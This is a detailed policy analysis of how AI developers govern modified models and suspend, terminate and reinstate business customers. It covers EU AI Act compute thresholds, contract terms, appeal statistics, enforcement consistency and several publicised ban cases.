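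Alternatively, governments could require the original developers to limit dangerous modifications. Developers are fewer and richer than those who modify their models, and the checks at OpenAI and Microsoft already work roughly this way. But a developer can't foresee every modification, and it might protect itself by forbidding harmless ones. If its precautions fail, the regulator might also have no power over the modifier. With open weights, the developer's best chance to prevent dangerous modifications is before release.

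The least intrusive option is to issue voluntary guidance and clarify tort law, the rules under which people can claim compensation for harm. This would need no new regulatory regime, but Williams and colleagues doubt that it would be enough. They found surprisingly few verified cases of harm from modified models, possibly because it is hard to prove that the modification caused the harm. A rejected tenant, for example, would struggle to show that the startup's fine-tuning, rather than the original model or the landlord, caused the rejection.

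Williams and colleagues recommend issuing guidance now and, wherever governments regulate original developers, requiring those developers to reduce the risks of modification. They would regulate modifiers directly only if modifiers could still raise the risk to an unacceptable level. Their plan suits hosted fine-tuning better than open weights, for which direct rules will probably be needed sooner. Henderson and Lemley prefer statutes to private rules, and for tenant screening statutes are probably the simplest approach, because a law against housing discrimination can apply no matter who trained the model.

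### When a fine-tuner becomes a provider in the EU

Under the EU's AI Act, very few of those who modify a general-purpose model take on the duties of a model "provider", which include keeping technical documentation and publishing a summary of the training data. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, someone who modifies a model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into training the original. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) adds that the new provider's duties cover only the modification. The threshold doesn't apply to the original developer, whose further training counts as part of the same model.

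The rule measures computing in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations a computer performs. If the startup fine-tunes an open-weight model with 70 billion parameters whose original training took 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the threshold is a third of that, or 10²⁴ FLOP.

The startup has 20,000 rental applications of about 5,000 tokens each (a token is a word or part of a word), which makes 100 million tokens. It runs through them three times. A common rule of thumb puts training at six FLOP per parameter per token:

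6 × 70 billion parameters × 300 million tokens ≈ 1.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP

The threshold is nearly 8,000 times higher, so the startup would have to train on about 2.4 trillion tokens to reach it. The startup would still be the provider of its screening tool, which is a separate role under the Act.

Developers don't always publish their training compute. If the modifier can't find or estimate the figure, the law firm Freshfields explains that it should use a threshold of a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for models the Act classes as posing systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP for others. The second threshold, about 3.3 × 10²² FLOP, is roughly 260 times what the startup used, but only a thirtieth of the threshold based on the model's real training compute. A modifier can therefore face a stricter limit because the developer didn't publish the figure.

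The threshold's weakness is that it measures how much training a modification takes, not how much it changes the model. Williams and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning that improved a model's abilities typically cost less than 1% of the original training. A company could therefore make a model much more capable, and perhaps more dangerous, while staying far below one third. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) describes the threshold as a presumption and says the Commission judges case by case whether a modification has significantly changed a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. On that reading, the Commission could still treat a model with a small but dangerous modification as a new model, but its own FAQ presents the one-third figure as the test.

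## What happens to a company that is cut off, and can it appeal?

The tenant-screening startup could lose access to its model overnight because it depends on an API, unlike a company that runs downloaded weights. Landlords who use its tool would find out when the tool stopped working.

### From a warning to a closed account

Short of a ban, a developer can refuse a single request, send a warning, slow the customer down, block one end user or withdraw one model. Suspension is a temporary loss of access, and termination is a permanent one. Anthropic lists warnings, suspension and termination as examples of its responses to a violation. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Usage Policy* (2026) adds throttling, which limits how quickly a customer can send requests. Throttling would barely affect the startup if its landlords sent 30 applications a day, but it could be nearly as bad as a suspension for a customer-service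 chatbot that answers thousands of people an hour.

A mild sanction is often enough when a single end user caused the problem. Under its May 2025 Services Agreement, OpenAI may ask a customer to suspend an end user who breaks the rules, and may suspend that user itself if the customer doesn't act promptly.

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI promises to start with the mildest sanction, and OpenAI's terms have become less generous. Under its 2023 business terms, OpenAI could suspend a customer for breaking its policies if the violations were "repeated or material", and it promised to make reasonable efforts to let the customer resolve the problem first. Under the 2025 terms, a single violation is enough. OpenAI now promises only to try to notify the customer beforehand, and it may skip the notice when it reasonably needs to act sooner.

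Builders of GPTs, customised versions of ChatGPT that they can share, have even less protection. OpenAI may remove a GPT "at any time for any reason without notice". If the startup offered its screening tool as a GPT and OpenAI removed it, the startup would have no contractual grounds to complain.

### What the contracts promise

The table compares Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, dated 17 June 2025 according to ConductAtlas, with the May 2025 edition of OpenAI's agreement. OpenAI replaced that edition in January 2026, and ConductAtlas recorded further changes to OpenAI's business terms in June and July, so OpenAI customers should check their current terms.

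| | Anthropic | OpenAI, May 2025 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Grounds for suspension | Reasonable belief that the customer or a user has broken the rules; a threat to the service; legal or cost problems; loss of a supplier | A violation by the customer; a legal requirement; a security emergency |
| Notice of suspension | Reasonable efforts to give written notice | Reasonable efforts to give notice beforehand, with exceptions |
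| Termination for a breach | 30 days' notice describing the breach, during which the customer can fix it | 30 days to fix the breach after written notice |
| Termination without a breach | 30 days' notice | No general right during the agreed term |
| Compensation for a suspension | None | Usually no lost profits, and a cap of 12 months' payments |
| Disputes | Arbitration after 45 days of informal talks | Arbitration after 60 days |

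The 30 days to fix a breach protect customers less than they seem to, because suspension can take effect immediately and neither company limits how long it may last. A startup that Anthropic suspends for a month loses the same service during that month as one whose contract has ended, but Anthropic doesn't have to describe the breach or wait for the startup to fix it.

A customer suspended for a real violation can end the suspension by fixing the problem. If a landlord had used the tool to forge references, the startup could close the landlord's account and ask Anthropic to restore its own access. If a classifier had wrongly flagged ordinary rental applications, the startup would have nothing to fix and would have to convince Anthropic that no violation happened.

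Anthropic can suspend a customer if it reasonably believes that somebody broke the rules, so a mistaken suspension can be consistent with its contract. OpenAI's 2025 clause on violations applies when the customer "violates" the agreement or policies, and doesn't mention belief. A customer that had broken no rule could therefore argue that OpenAI had no right to suspend it, though it might gain little by winning that argument.

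Suppose the startup has 300 landlords who each pay $100 a month, and it spends $20,000 a year on the model. A long suspension drives away half the landlords, costing the startup $15,000 a month in revenue. Anthropic's terms exclude liability for any consequence of a suspension. If the startup could show that Anthropic had no reasonable grounds, it might argue that this exclusion didn't apply, but the terms also bar claims for lost profits and cap liability at the previous 12 months' fees, which here is $20,000. OpenAI's limits are similar, with exceptions for gross negligence and wilful misconduct. In practice, the startup would bear nearly all of the loss.

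The startup might also owe money for a service it could no longer use. OpenAI's fees are generally non-refundable, and any unpaid minimum commitment falls due when the agreement ends, unless the customer ended it because of OpenAI's breach. If the startup had promised to spend $120,000 and had paid $40,000 when OpenAI ended the agreement, it would owe the other $80,000 immediately. OpenAI's *Service credit terms* also allow OpenAI to suspend or cancel a prepaid balance, within the limits of the law, and a customer that tries to sell its credits can lose them without a refund. Anthropic's commercial terms don't promise to refund a suspended customer, and a separate document covers prepaid credits.

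Whether a customer can still access its data after a ban depends on where it kept that data. The startup stores applications and recommendations in its own database, so it would lose little. A firm whose employees work inside Claude or ChatGPT may lose their conversations and saved instructions. OpenAI deletes customer content within 30 days of termination but may keep abusive material. It may also share information about that material with others where reasonably necessary to prevent harm, so a mistaken finding could still affect a company after its account closes. Anthropic's terms recognise the customer's rights in its inputs and outputs but set no period for downloading them after a ban.

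### Belo and the accounts that came back

On Friday 17 April 2026, Anthropic cut off more than 60 Claude accounts belonging to Belo, a financial technology company in Argentina. Belo's chief technology officer, Pato Molina, published Anthropic's email on X. According to NDTV's *Anthropic's Claude Shut Down Firm Without Explanation, Claims CTO And Issues Warning*, Anthropic wrote that its automated systems had detected "a high volume of signals" that violated its usage policy, and that its team had reviewed them. Anthropic did not identify a specific rule or conversation. Belo could appeal by filling in a Google form.

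Belo's staff lost their integrations, their conversation histories and the reusable instructions they had written for Claude. Anthropic restored access after about 15 hours, and Molina called the suspension a false positive. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude* (2026) notes that nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether the appeal or the bad publicity brought the accounts back, though Molina credited Twitter.

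Anthropic had to reverse the decision within a day, even though its team had reviewed and confirmed the signals, a step meant to prevent this kind of mistake. A phone call to Belo might have settled the matter before 60 people lost a day's work.

A few days earlier, Anthropic had suspended the account of Peter Steinberger, the creator of the open-source agent framework OpenClaw, for suspicious activity. Shopifreaks' *Anthropic briefly suspended OpenClaw creator Peter Steinberger’s account for suspicious activity* (2026) reports that he too got his account back within hours, after he posted about it on X and an Anthropic engineer publicly offered to help. Two cases don't show that public complaints work better than the form, especially since people mainly hear about the complaints that spread, but both men had an audience, which most small companies don't.

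In *Anthropic bans orgs without warning*, an employee of an agricultural technology company, alpinisme, gives an unverified account of a ban. About 70 colleagues received separate emails suspending their Claude accounts, each inviting the recipient to appeal individually. Only by comparing messages did they learn that Anthropic had banned the whole organisation. They submitted the form and also wrote to the Anthropic employee who had replied to Molina, but had heard nothing after a day and a half. The company's separate API account kept working, and the company received a renewal bill for it, but administrators couldn't see the usage or charges because Anthropic had banned their email addresses. If this report is accurate, a deployer could have a live product that nobody on its staff can manage.

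OpenAI made a larger mistake of its own when a fault wrongly suspended "some user accounts", as it admitted on its status page. It didn't say how many. Pulsetic's *Some users may experience issues accessing OpenAI accounts* (2026), a dated copy of the notice, shows that OpenAI began investigating on 5 June 2026 and reported a full recovery in under three hours. But that evening it was still finding more suspended users and repairing their subscriptions, and it closed the incident the next morning, about 17 hours after it began. An OpenAI employee later gave the date as 5 July in a forum reply, apparently by mistake.

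That reply went to Madbaron (2026), who had complained of a wrongful ban in *Banned for no reason, terrible support*. Madbaron believed that people who had waited for OpenAI to fix the fault got their accounts back, while those who had appealed at once received a final refusal. The staff member first suggested a new support ticket and an individual review, but after checking the case wrote that OpenAI had banned Madbaron a day before the fault and that a specialised team had reviewed the appeal by hand. Outsiders can't establish who was right, but the exchange confirms OpenAI's rule that support staff can't reverse a final appeal decision or start a second review.

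Google has had similar trouble with Antigravity, its coding tool. A reply to vrbarros in *Suspended from Antigravity & Gemini Code Assist*, on Google's developer forum, announced an automated "unban" for all affected accounts. Like Belo's, these cases mostly involve people using an AI product in their own work, so they are weaker evidence about how often developers wrongly cut off a company's API access.

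The complaints about OpenAI in November are even harder to judge. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Users Report Closures of Free API, Shared Team and Pro Accounts* (2026) describes them as unverified. *突发：OpenAI开始大规模封号* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, lists the groups that complained most, including people who had resold free API credit, shared accounts or turned OpenAI's coding tool into an unofficial API. OpenAI has good reason to stop all of these practices. Others insisted that they had done none of these things. OpenAI had published no explanation when the article appeared, so it is impossible to tell mistakes from ordinary enforcement.

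### How often appeals succeed

Anthropic publishes how many accounts it bans, how many appeals it receives and how many bans it reverses. The overturn rate is the share of appeals that end in a reversal.

| Half-year | Accounts banned | Appeals | Reversals | Overturn rate | Reversals as a share of all bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% | 0.14% |
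| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% | 0.14% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% | 0.37% |

In the latest half-year, bans and appeals both rose nearly eightfold, while reversals rose about 25-fold. Anthropic gives no reason for the change. It may have made more mistakes, handled appeals more generously, or reinstated many people together after a single faulty detector banned them. The totals are consistent with all three explanations, which have very different implications for how well the system works.

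The overturn rate also can't show how many bans were wrong. If every reversal corrected a mistake and nobody else had a good case, Anthropic wrongly banned 42,000 accounts, or 0.37% of the total. If bans that weren't appealed were wrong as often as appealed bans were overturned, it wrongly banned about 1.2 million. Neither assumption is plausible. The larger figure is too high because a spammer with a hundred accounts will open another instead of appealing. The smaller figure leaves out innocent people who never see the email or decide that a form isn't worth the effort, as well as any appeals that Anthropic wrongly refuses.

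Restoring an account can also be a mistake. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* describes a complaint against OpenAI over a man who allegedly used ChatGPT to harass his former girlfriend. According to the complaint, OpenAI's automated system flagged him in August 2025 for "Mass Casualty Weapons" and deactivated his account. A member of the safety team reviewed the account the next day and restored it, although the chat logs named people he was targeting. The man was arrested in January 2026. If the allegations are true, the rate of successful appeals would count that reversal as a corrected error.

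The figures are even less informative about businesses, because Anthropic counts them together with consumers. If it wrongly banned 1,000 companies and reinstated them all, they would make up about 2% of the 42,000 reversals in the first half of 2026, and the total would not reveal them. Anthropic also does not explain whether Belo's suspension counts as one ban or as more than 60, so a company with thousands of customers may count for no more than one fake account.

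OpenAI doesn't appear to publish a series on bans, appeals and reversals comparable to Anthropic's, although it publishes how many reports of child abuse material it makes. Anthropic is easier to criticise partly because it has disclosed more.

### Notice, reasons, a hearing and an independent reviewer

A business facing a public regulator can normally expect to be told what it is accused of, get reasons, respond to them and have someone independent review the decision. AI developers are private suppliers and don't owe their customers all of this, but these are sensible tests for a sanction that can stop a company from trading.

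Companies get poor notice of suspensions. Belo learned of its suspension from the email announcing it, which both contracts allow. Some of the users who complained in November wrote that they had received no email. Anthropic could easily improve this by writing first to a company's administrators, who are better placed than 70 separate employees to find out what happened.

The reasons given to companies can be vague. Anthropic told Belo only that it had violated the usage policy, which contains dozens of prohibitions. In *Account Deactivated* (2026), an unverified complaint on OpenAI's forum, a customer whose organisation lost access on 9 July reported a similarly general email about activity that OpenAI's policies didn't permit. Under its contracts, Anthropic must detail the breach if it wants to end the agreement in 30 days, but not if it suspends the customer immediately.

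A right of reply is of little use to a company that hasn't been told why it was cut off. Belo could reply through a form, but had to guess what to deny. The agricultural company wondered whether discussing fertiliser or GPS satellites had set off an alarm. If it had been told that fertiliser was the problem, one paragraph about its business might have been enough.

An appeal also goes to the company that imposed the ban. Anthropic invites banned users to ask for a review, but its commercial terms contain no appeal procedure, no deadline for an answer and no promise that a different person will decide. OpenAI can make a refusal final after one appeal. 机器之心 describes a case in which OpenAI banned a security researcher for "Cyber Abuse" and took 11 days to restore the account and apologise, explaining that it had never prohibited reverse engineering. A delay that long could put a startup out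 of business if its customers, such as landlords with flats to fill, can't wait.

Arbitration offers an independent reviewer. Under Anthropic's terms, a single arbitrator hears the dispute in San Francisco, or in Dublin if the customer is in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK. The customer must send a notice and wait 45 days before starting, and it can't join other banned customers in a class action. By then it will probably have moved to another model or closed. Arbitration can help a company recover a modest sum, within the liability cap, but it is a poor way to regain access to an account.

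### The case for speed and secrecy

Developers have good reasons to cut off access before explaining why. If someone is using a model to break into a hospital's computers, a week's notice would give them more time to finish. Detailed explanations can also help guilty customers more than innocent ones. A fraud ring that learned which phrase had triggered a classifier would change the phrase, open new accounts and carry on.

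Anthropic also receives too many appeals to hold anything like a hearing for each one. It received about 2,200 a day in the first half of 2026, many of them presumably from people who had broken the rules and hoped to get away with it.

These arguments justify less secrecy than the developers practise. Telling Belo that the suspected violation was fraud, or malware, would have revealed very little about how Anthropic detects either. The need for speed justifies cutting off access at once in an emergency, but not a slow or silent review afterwards. An established company can't easily evade a ban, so the developer can usually phone it without much risk.

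The cost of having people review appeals is not an obvious obstacle for a company of Anthropic's size. If a trained reviewer spent ten minutes on each of the 398,000 appeals, that would take about 66,000 hours, or the work of about 64 people employed full time for six months. Businesses would make up a small fraction of the appeals, so reviewers could spend much longer on each of theirs. These figures are rough, since difficult cases take longer and reviewers need managers and training.

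If only one activity poses a risk, a developer can also suspend just that activity. In its 2025 agreement, OpenAI promises to make reasonable efforts to keep a suspension narrow in a security emergency. If a thief used the startup's stolen key to write malware, OpenAI could cancel the key and leave the landlords' service running under a new one.

### How far European law helps

The European Union has laws that require notice, reasons and appeals, but most of them are aimed at other kinds of business.

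The Digital Services Act comes closest to meeting the tests above. Besides the duty to give reasons, it requires larger online platforms to run a free complaints system whose decisions aren't made by software alone. Users can also take a dispute to a certified outside body, although its decision isn't binding. Anthropic accepts that the Act covers "certain features of Claude.ai", its own chat service, and publishes reports on them. But if Edwards and colleagues are right about the Act's scope, the startup would have none of these rights because it uses the API.

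The EU's 2019 platform-to-business regulation requires covered services to give a business reasons when they suspend it and normally 30 days' notice before they terminate its account, with exceptions such as repeated violations. All but the smallest services must also have an internal complaints system and name outside mediators. Belo lacked roughly these protections. But the regulation covers only search engines and services through which businesses offer goods or services to consumers, such as online marketplaces and app stores. A startup uses an API to build its product, not to offer it to consumers, so the regulation probably doesn't apply.

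Developers may be moving towards offering services that the regulation covers. OpenAI now lets businesses manage listings inside ChatGPT and set up agents that deal with its users. If consumers can book or buy through those agents, a business that OpenAI removes would have a much better argument that the regulation applies. The protection may not last, because the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to repeal the regulation.

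The Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, gives cloud customers the right to switch providers. Their contracts must let them leave on no more than two months' notice, take their data with them and retrieve it for at least 30 days after the move. A hosted AI model may well count as a cloud service, but this isn't settled. The switching rules are also meant for customers that have decided to leave, whereas a suspended customer usually wants to come back.

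The Act's rules on unfair terms may be more useful. They can cancel terms about data that one business imposes on another, and they presume it unfair to stop the weaker party from getting a copy of its data within a reasonable time after the contract ends. They also presume it unfair to end the contract at unreasonably short notice without serious grounds. A developer would reply that a suspected violation is a serious ground, and that a ban concerns access to a model rather than to data. So a European company in Belo's position would have a fair chance of recovering its conversation histories under the Act, but a much poorer chance of regaining access to Claude.

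### Taking the developer to court

Lawsuits by banned businesses against AI developers are rare, if there are any at all, but that doesn't show that companies accept their bans. Arbitration keeps disputes out of the courts and usually out of the news, customers can recover only small sums, and a company that has just lost its main tool has more urgent things to pay for than lawyers. PulseAugur summarises a Reddit post by someone gathering suspended EU customers of Anthropic to explore their legal options, but the post doesn't show that anyone has filed a claim.

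In the closest known case, Legion, a San Jose company that makes AI tools for lawyers, sued the US government rather than Anthropic after losing access to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. According to TechSpot, the Commerce Department had ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic turned both models off for everyone while it worked out how to comply. *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Legion employs developers in Canada, so the order affected it directly.

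Anthropic's terms allow it to suspend a service that the law prohibits, without liability for the customer's losses, so a suit against Anthropic would probably have failed. Legion instead asked the court to review the order itself, and claimed that the harm was immediate, irreparable and a threat to its existence, according to 凤凰网科技's *被切断AI模型访问，Anthropic客户起诉美国政府* (2026). It argued that its industry moves so fast that it could never regain the ground it lost while the model was unavailable.

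A company that Anthropic had banned by mistake could make the same argument. The arbitration clause lets either side ask a court for equitable relief, including an emergency order to restore access. That is the only formal remedy likely to come in time. The company would need a lawyer within days and evidence that money couldn't repair the damage. It would also have to persuade a judge that Anthropic's belief was unreasonable, probably before Anthropic had explained that belief to the company.

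## Are the rules enforced consistently?

A developer enforces its rules consistently if companies that break the same rule equally seriously and equally often, under the same version of the policy, face about the same chance of discovery and about the same sanction. Anthropic's mistaken suspension of Belo can't show whether it meets that standard, because one case doesn't show how it treats other companies with similar traffic.

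Discovery and sanction need separate tests, because a violator's risk of losing access is the product of two chances:

chance of losing access = chance of detection × chance of a ban once detected

Suppose a developer bans 90% of the violators it detects, whoever they are, but detects half of those that buy from it directly and only 10% of those that reach its models through a router. A direct customer that breaks the rules then has a 45% chance of losing access, and a router's customer has a 9% chance. The direct customer is five times as likely to lose access, even though the developer bans detected violators from both groups at the same rate.

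The standard applies to four comparisons:

- **Across customers:** a tenant-screening startup and a large property company that both skip human review should face the same consequences.
- **Over time:** a violation in March should cost as much as the same violation in November, provided the rule hasn't changed. OpenAI's changelog has 14 entries since February 2021, so the version matters.
- **Across developers:** this comparison is fair only for rules that two developers share. A chatbot that openly campaigns for a candidate breaks OpenAI's policy and can comply with Anthropic's, but that is a difference between rules.
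- **Across channels:** a customer using Claude or GPT through a cloud company should face the same enforcement as one that buys directly.

### What audits of custom GPTs found

Nobody outside OpenAI can list the businesses that build on its API, so researchers have studied custom GPTs, which OpenAI lists in a public store. A GPT's creator can add Actions, which connect it to an outside service and may send that service what the user types. OpenAI requires GPTs that use outside services to link to a privacy policy, and researchers can check whether they comply without seeing anyone's conversations.

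The largest of these audits, *An In-Depth Investigation of Data Collection in LLM App Ecosystems* (2024), gathered 119,274 GPTs and 4,592 Actions from OpenAI's store and other catalogues. It used a language model to identify what data each Action collected and whether the privacy policy disclosed it. Nearly half of the Actions collected at least five kinds of data, and only 5.8% clearly disclosed what they collected. Several collected passwords, which OpenAI expressly forbids.

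*Tracking GPTs Third Party Service* (2025) reports that OpenAI requires a privacy-policy link for outside domains but doesn't review what the policy says. Of the links for 109 domains, 92 (84%) opened. Nine were invalid, including a placeholder address that the creator had never replaced, and five led only to the service's homepage.

The newest audit, *Do No Harm?* (2026), examined medical GPTs. Of the 170 that had Actions, only 73 (43%) had a privacy policy the researchers could open, and seven linked to an unrelated policy.

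The 2025 study found 84% compliance among domains, while the 2026 study found 43% among medical GPTs, so the two figures don't show that compliance fell. If 50 GPTs used one service with a dead link, counting by domain would give one failure and counting by GPT would give 50.

Even so, OpenAI could find dead links by running a simple program every night, so the fact that so many remained suggests it did little to enforce this rule. Weak enforcement could still be consistent if OpenAI ignored the rule for everyone, though this would protect users poorly. To show unequal treatment, an audit would also need the GPTs that OpenAI had already removed for dead links, and these no longer appear in the store.

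*GPT Store Mining and Analysis* (2024) identified six kinds of security risk and measured how common they were among 1,000 GPTs. Because the researchers chose GPTs that already looked risky, the results don't show how common rule violations were in the whole store. The researchers did find "AI girlfriend" GPTs, although OpenAI's rules at the time banned GPTs dedicated to romantic companionship.

That rule also shows why comparing enforcement over time is difficult. OpenAI's general usage policies of November 2026 forbid sexual role-play involving minors but do not ban romantic companions for adults. A GPT that broke the rules in 2024 might therefore comply today, and OpenAI could leave it in the store and still be consistent.

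These audits reveal little about companies that build on the API. Many GPT creators are individuals with no contract beyond OpenAI's standard terms and no revenue to lose. An auditor of API products would first have to find out which model each product used, and many companies don't disclose this. The audits also relied mostly on descriptions and linked documents, so they couldn't detect a GPT that looked harmless but behaved badly.

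### What developers disclose about enforcement

Developers could answer many of these questions by publishing their own records. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), scores them on what they make public. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) asked whether each company disclosed how it enforced its usage policy, whether it told users why when it acted against them, and whether it disclosed a way to appeal.

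Klyman drew on those results in 2024. All ten developers in the index published their rules, but only three disclosed how they enforced them and only two gave users any justification for enforcement. Several companies explained more about how their policies worked in the index's 2024 edition.

The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies and replaced the questions about justifications and appeals with questions about enforcement statistics and regional differences in policy. It therefore can't show whether more developers explain their bans now than in 2023, when two did.

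The 2025 edition has five indicators on usage policies. Two cover who may use the model and for what, and all 13 companies met both. The other three cover how a company enforces its policy, how often it does so, and whether the policy varies by region.

| Indicators met, out of five | Companies |
|---|---|
| Five | Anthropic |
| Four | AI21 Labs, Amazon, Google, IBM, Writer |
| Three | Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI, xAI |
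| Two | Meta |

Meta earned no points for enforcement. Neither did OpenAI, whose third point was for stating that its policy is the same everywhere. According to Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, OpenAI answered the question about enforcement by saying that its model could refuse to use the image generator if a prompt might break the rules. In 2024, OpenAI had earned the enforcement point by describing human reviewers, automated classifiers, warnings, suspensions and bans.

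OpenAI had presumably not stopped doing those things, since the 2025 answer came from a document about one model, o3, and the company's current documentation describes parts of the process in detail. But OpenAI publishes few figures that would help readers judge whether it enforces its rules consistently. Its *Trust & transparency* counts child-abuse reports and government requests for user data, including 620 requests in the first half of 2026 for information other than content. Neither count shows how OpenAI treats businesses that break its rules.

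According to Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, Anthropic earned its point for enforcement statistics just for its half-yearly totals of bans, appeals and reversals. The scorers' example of a good disclosure is a more detailed quarterly report that counts violations for each category of prohibited use and gives the action taken. A company would also earn the point by stating that it didn't enforce its policy at all. The scoring measures openness, so a developer could get full marks and still enforce its rules arbitrarily.

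Companies have also become less willing to take part. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 30% of the companies it contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% the year before. Anthropic didn't, so the researchers compiled its report from public documents, and Anthropic then commented on it.

### Who noticed the violation?

The best-known cases of OpenAI cutting off a business followed scrutiny from outsiders. In January 2024, the startup Delphi used OpenAI's technology to build Dean.Bot for We Deserve Better, a political committee that supported Dean Phillips, a congressman running against Joe Biden for the Democratic presidential nomination. The chatbot imitated Phillips. When *The Washington Post* asked the committee about OpenAI's ban on political campaigning, the committee said it had asked Delphi to switch to other models. OpenAI then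 suspended Delphi's account, and Delphi took the bot down.

OpenAI said the developer had knowingly broken its rules against campaigning and against impersonating people without consent. The committee had advertised the bot openly, so finding it required no access to OpenAI's logs. OpenAI may have been investigating before the newspaper called, but it acted only after the story became public.

In November 2025, the consumer group PIRG published tests of toys that contain AI chatbots. One was Kumma, a teddy bear from the Singapore company FoloToy that used OpenAI's GPT-4o. Kumma told the testers where to find knives and matches, and in longer conversations it discussed sexual practices in detail. OpenAI's policy of 29 October 2025 had then been in force for about two weeks. Within days of the report, OpenAI confirmed that it had suspended FoloToy for breaking its policies, and FoloToy withdrew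 its products for a safety review.

The suspension seems to have been short. FoloToy put Kumma back on sale about a week later, and *Futurism* reported that customers could choose OpenAI's newer GPT-5.1 models to run it. OpenAI may have restored FoloToy's access after checking its improvements, which would be reasonable. But OpenAI published no account of what FoloToy had changed, so other toy makers couldn't learn from the case what OpenAI expects.

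OpenAI would find it harder to explain missing the problem with Kumma, FoloToy's toy, than missing a customer's failure to provide human review. A developer can't see whether a landlord reads a recommendation, but OpenAI's own model wrote Kumma's unsuitable answers. FoloToy's instructions with each request probably also made clear that the model was playing a toy. A classifier could therefore have caught the problem, unless the contract or the volume of traffic limited what OpenAI examined.

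PIRG soon found similar problems with a toy rabbit from another company, Alilo, which advertised that it used an OpenAI model. OpenAI told *Ars Technica* that it was investigating, but that it had no direct relationship with Alilo and had seen no API activity from its domain. If Alilo was reaching the model through an intermediary, OpenAI could not close its account as it had closed FoloToy's. Two toy makers with similar faults could then face different consequences because they bought access to the model in different ways. OpenAI's 2026 approval rule for intermediaries addresses this gap, but it is too new to judge its effect.

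The table sets these two cases beside two from 2026 in which no outsider is known to have raised the alarm.

| Case | Who raised the alarm | What the developer did | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dean.Bot, January 2024 | Journalists | Suspended Delphi | The bot went offline |
| Kumma, November 2025 | Consumer group | Suspended FoloToy | The toy returned, apparently with OpenAI models |
| Belo, April 2026 | Anthropic's automated systems | Suspended more than 60 accounts | Anthropic restored them after about 15 hours |
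| Security researcher, 2026 | Apparently OpenAI itself | Banned the researcher for "Cyber Abuse" | OpenAI apologised and restored access after 11 days |

The table overrepresents violations found by outsiders and bans on innocent customers, because the public hears about a violation when a reporter or campaigner finds it, and about a ban when an innocent customer complains. A fraudulent company that OpenAI catches in its first week has good reason to keep quiet. Developers do find serious abuse themselves, such as the romance scams that OpenAI traced to ChatGPT accounts.

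The two older cases support a narrower conclusion, that companies could have kept operating similar products if no journalist or campaigner had tested them. Dean.Bot operated in public and Kumma was on sale, yet OpenAI is not known to have acted against either until outsiders asked about it.

### What happens to safety researchers

Outside testers have exposed violations that developers missed, but the rules may forbid their work. OpenAI's current policy bans "unsolicited safety testing" and circumventing its safeguards, but doesn't define either phrase. OpenAI also lets customers use its models for research, evaluation and benchmarking, with limits on using the results to train rival models. A researcher who measures how often a model gives dangerous medical advice could reasonably call the work evaluation, while OpenAI could call it unsolicited safety testing.

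The ban is sensible because someone probing for ways to make a model explain nerve agents sends the same prompts whether they plan to publish a paper or make a weapon. A developer can't exempt everyone who claims to be a researcher, so OpenAI and Anthropic offer authorised routes for testing and reporting flaws. Anthropic has a public form for reporting security vulnerabilities and runs private programmes that pay people who find flaws. Wan and colleagues found that OpenAI described its bounty programme for AI flaws in detail, while Anthropic left out key terms.

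Those programmes mainly cover weaknesses in models and systems. A researcher studying whether OpenAI treats small toy makers more harshly than large ones would have no obvious programme to join.

In 2024, Klyman cited research showing that none of seven major developers with usage policies gave researchers a comprehensive exemption. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for protection. Klyman worries that thorough enforcement can itself keep researchers out. If a developer enforced a ban on testing consistently, it would remove the people best placed to notice inconsistent enforcement of its other rules.

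AI developers sometimes suspend researchers, although nobody publishes a count. In late 2023 the film artist Reid Southen showed that Midjourney, an image generator, could produce pictures closely resembling frames from well-known films. He says Midjourney banned him after he published his first results. Ordinary users presumably made similar pictures for fun and kept their accounts. Midjourney could answer that Southen was deliberately trying to produce infringing images. That difference matters, but punishing the person who reports a problem more severely than those who cause it discourages reports.

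In 2026 OpenAI banned a security researcher for work that it later said it had never prohibited. Other people doing the same work presumably kept their access.

### Innocent explanations

Different outcomes aren't necessarily unfair, because cases that look alike from outside may differ in ways the developer knows about. A request for the lethal dose of a painkiller is more worrying from a chatbot for teenagers than from a hospital. A first violation deserves a lighter sanction than a fifth. A developer may also see less of one customer's traffic than another's, because the customer has zero data retention or reaches the model through a cloud company that does its own monitoring.

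Of the possible explanations for uneven enforcement, custom contracts are the hardest for outsiders to check. Anthropic can tailor its rules for some governments, and OpenAI weighs a partner's identity, planned use, safeguards and commitments before it grants an exception. Klyman warned in 2024 that such agreements create an imbalance of information. A company with an exception and its clients know it has permission, while regulators and the public may assume the published ban applies to everyone. If a reporter found an arms company using a model whose policy forbids weapons work, the reporter couldn't tell whether the developer was ignoring a violation or honouring a contract.

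Inconsistent enforcement could also be deliberate. A developer might go easier on a customer that pays a lot, or act faster when a case is embarrassing. Belo and Peter Steinberger, who both had an audience, got their accounts back sooner than the agricultural company or the security researcher, which suggests that publicity may help. But these are four cases from two developers, and one rests on an unverified post. The slower cases may also have been harder to investigate.

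Each explanation predicts a different pattern, so the right records could separate them.

| Explanation | What it predicts | Records that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Context | The same text leads to different outcomes when customers have different purposes | Written reasons for each decision |
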